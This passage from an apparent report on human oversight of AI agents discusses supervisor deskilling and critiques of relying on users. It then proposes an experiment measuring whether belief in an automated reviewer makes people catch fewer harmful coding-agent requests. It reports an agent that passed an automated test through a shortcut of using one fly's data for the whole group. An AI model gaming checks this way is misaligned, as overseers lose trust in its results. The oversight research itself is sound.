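Losing skill is a serious concern because skill in Python, unlike experience with agents, predicted success in the hidden-defect experiment. But much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about using AI in general, such as brain recordings of people writing essays with it, rather than catching agents' mistakes. This evidence makes a decline in supervisors' abilities plausible but does not show how large or fast it would be.

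They recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also favour breaks, rotation, planted faults and audits, which do not rely on tired people noticing that their judgement has worsened.

Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, object that companies rely on users to keep agents safe without giving them the authority or resources to do so. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. The user may also take the blame for a failure that the agent's builder or the employer could have prevented. Samir Passi co-wrote both critiques, so they are not fully independent.

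Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Looking up the answer would probably take less time. A company that requires developers to review such records should not expect them to do it unless it gives them the time.

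However, Passi and Singh also report a case in which human review worked. A biology laboratory was testing agents on the analysis of fruit fly movements. One agent's results were accurate enough that it would have passed the automated test, but the researchers examined its method and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

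The researchers had the expertise, records and time to find such problems, and doing so was their job. They also examined the agent's method, while the automated test checked only its results. A person who repeats the automated check may add much less. Wharton Human AI Research describes a study in which radiologists with an AI tool did no better on average than those without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. One reason was that they didn't account for often having the same information as the AI.

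### A study to isolate risk compensation

No experiment described so far shows how much less carefully people supervise an agent just because they feel protected. To measure this, a study would have to change what people believe about their protection while keeping the protection itself the same.

Suppose each participant answers 140 requests from a coding agent, seven of them harmful. An automated reviewer is running for everyone, and the harmful requests are of kinds it is known to miss. The researchers assign participants at random to three groups:

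- The first group hears nothing about the reviewer.
- The second learns that the reviewer screens the agent's actions.
- The third also learns which kinds of action it misses.

Everyone sees the same requests, so differences in the agent's reliability or the number of harmful requests cannot explain a difference between groups. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* used a similar control when it compared approval prompts, two of which contained the same facts arranged differently. If the second group catches less than the first, risk compensation is the most likely reason. The third group tests whether telling people plainly about the reviewer's gaps makes them careful again.

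The researchers also vary the stakes at random. They tell half of each group that approving a harmful request will cost them 25 cents of their bonus, and the other half that it will cost $5. Participants lose a smaller amount each time they refuse a harmless request, which discourages them from refusing everything. The harmful requests appear early for some participants and late for others, so the researchers can test whether the catch rate falls the longer people work, and whether it falls faster among people who feel protected.

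The study measures four outcomes:

- The catch rate is the main outcome.
- False refusals help explain a change in it. Suppose the catch rate falls from 60% to 45%. If false refusals also fall from 10% to 5%, sensitivity (d′) stays at about 1.5, so people have mainly become readier to approve, as in the rare-target searches that Caruso and colleagues reviewed. If false refusals stay at 10%, d′ falls to about 1.2, so people are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.
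- Time per request may show less effort, though it missed the lapse in the circuit-board experiment.
- The amount delegated shows whether people use the protection to do more. After the 140 requests, participants choose how many agents to run and which actions to auto-approve.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

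(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

independent decisions about harmful requests. But seven decisions by one person are not independent, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (7 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.2

Each group then needs 170 × 2.2 / 7, or about 54 people, which makes 162 for the three groups.

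Giving each person more harmful requests only slightly reduces the number of people needed. Doubling the requests to 14 lowers it from 54 to 44 per group, and no increase could bring it below 34. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 60% to 55%, would take far more people, about 480 per group. Testing whether high stakes reduce risk compensation would also take a larger study, because it means comparing the size of the effect at two levels of stakes.

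How much a 15-point fall matters depends on the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 83%, the number that get through rises from 6.8 to about 9.4 in every 100, an offset of about 8%. If the reviewer catches none, it rises from 40 to 55.

Dhanorkar and colleagues criticise research on human oversight for relying on artificial tasks and indirect measures. This study would directly measure what participants catch, but it would still be artificial. It would be less so if researchers recruited working developers, gave them copies of their own projects, and repeated the sessions over several weeks. Participants who are told nothing about a reviewer may assume that one exists, so researchers should ask participants at the end how protected they felt.

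### Reducing the deception

The study requires some deception because participants who know exactly what it is testing may behave differently. The design keeps this to a minimum by telling participants only true things about the reviewer and their bonus, although one group hears less than the others. Inventing a reviewer, or denying that one exists, would be harder to justify.

The planted requests are more clearly deceptive because they look like the agent's own. Researchers could ask participants beforehand to consent to a study in which some requests may be tests and the full purpose is explained afterwards. Airport screeners know that projected threats measure their performance, and their scores still predict how well they find real items. A warning would probably make every group more careful, so catch rates might be higher than in ordinary work, but comparing the groups would still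 be fair.

The wording of the consent form also matters. Yan's form told participants that there were no right or wrong answers. That puts people at ease but could make the decisions seem unimportant, which would interfere with a study of perceived stakes.

An ethics board should review the plan. Harmful commands should have no effect even if participants approve them, and nobody should lose money they brought to the study. Afterwards, the researchers should explain what they withheld and let participants withdraw their data. If the participants are employees, their employer should see only group results. Otherwise, people might reasonably refuse to take part, or supervise the agent far more carefully than they do at work.
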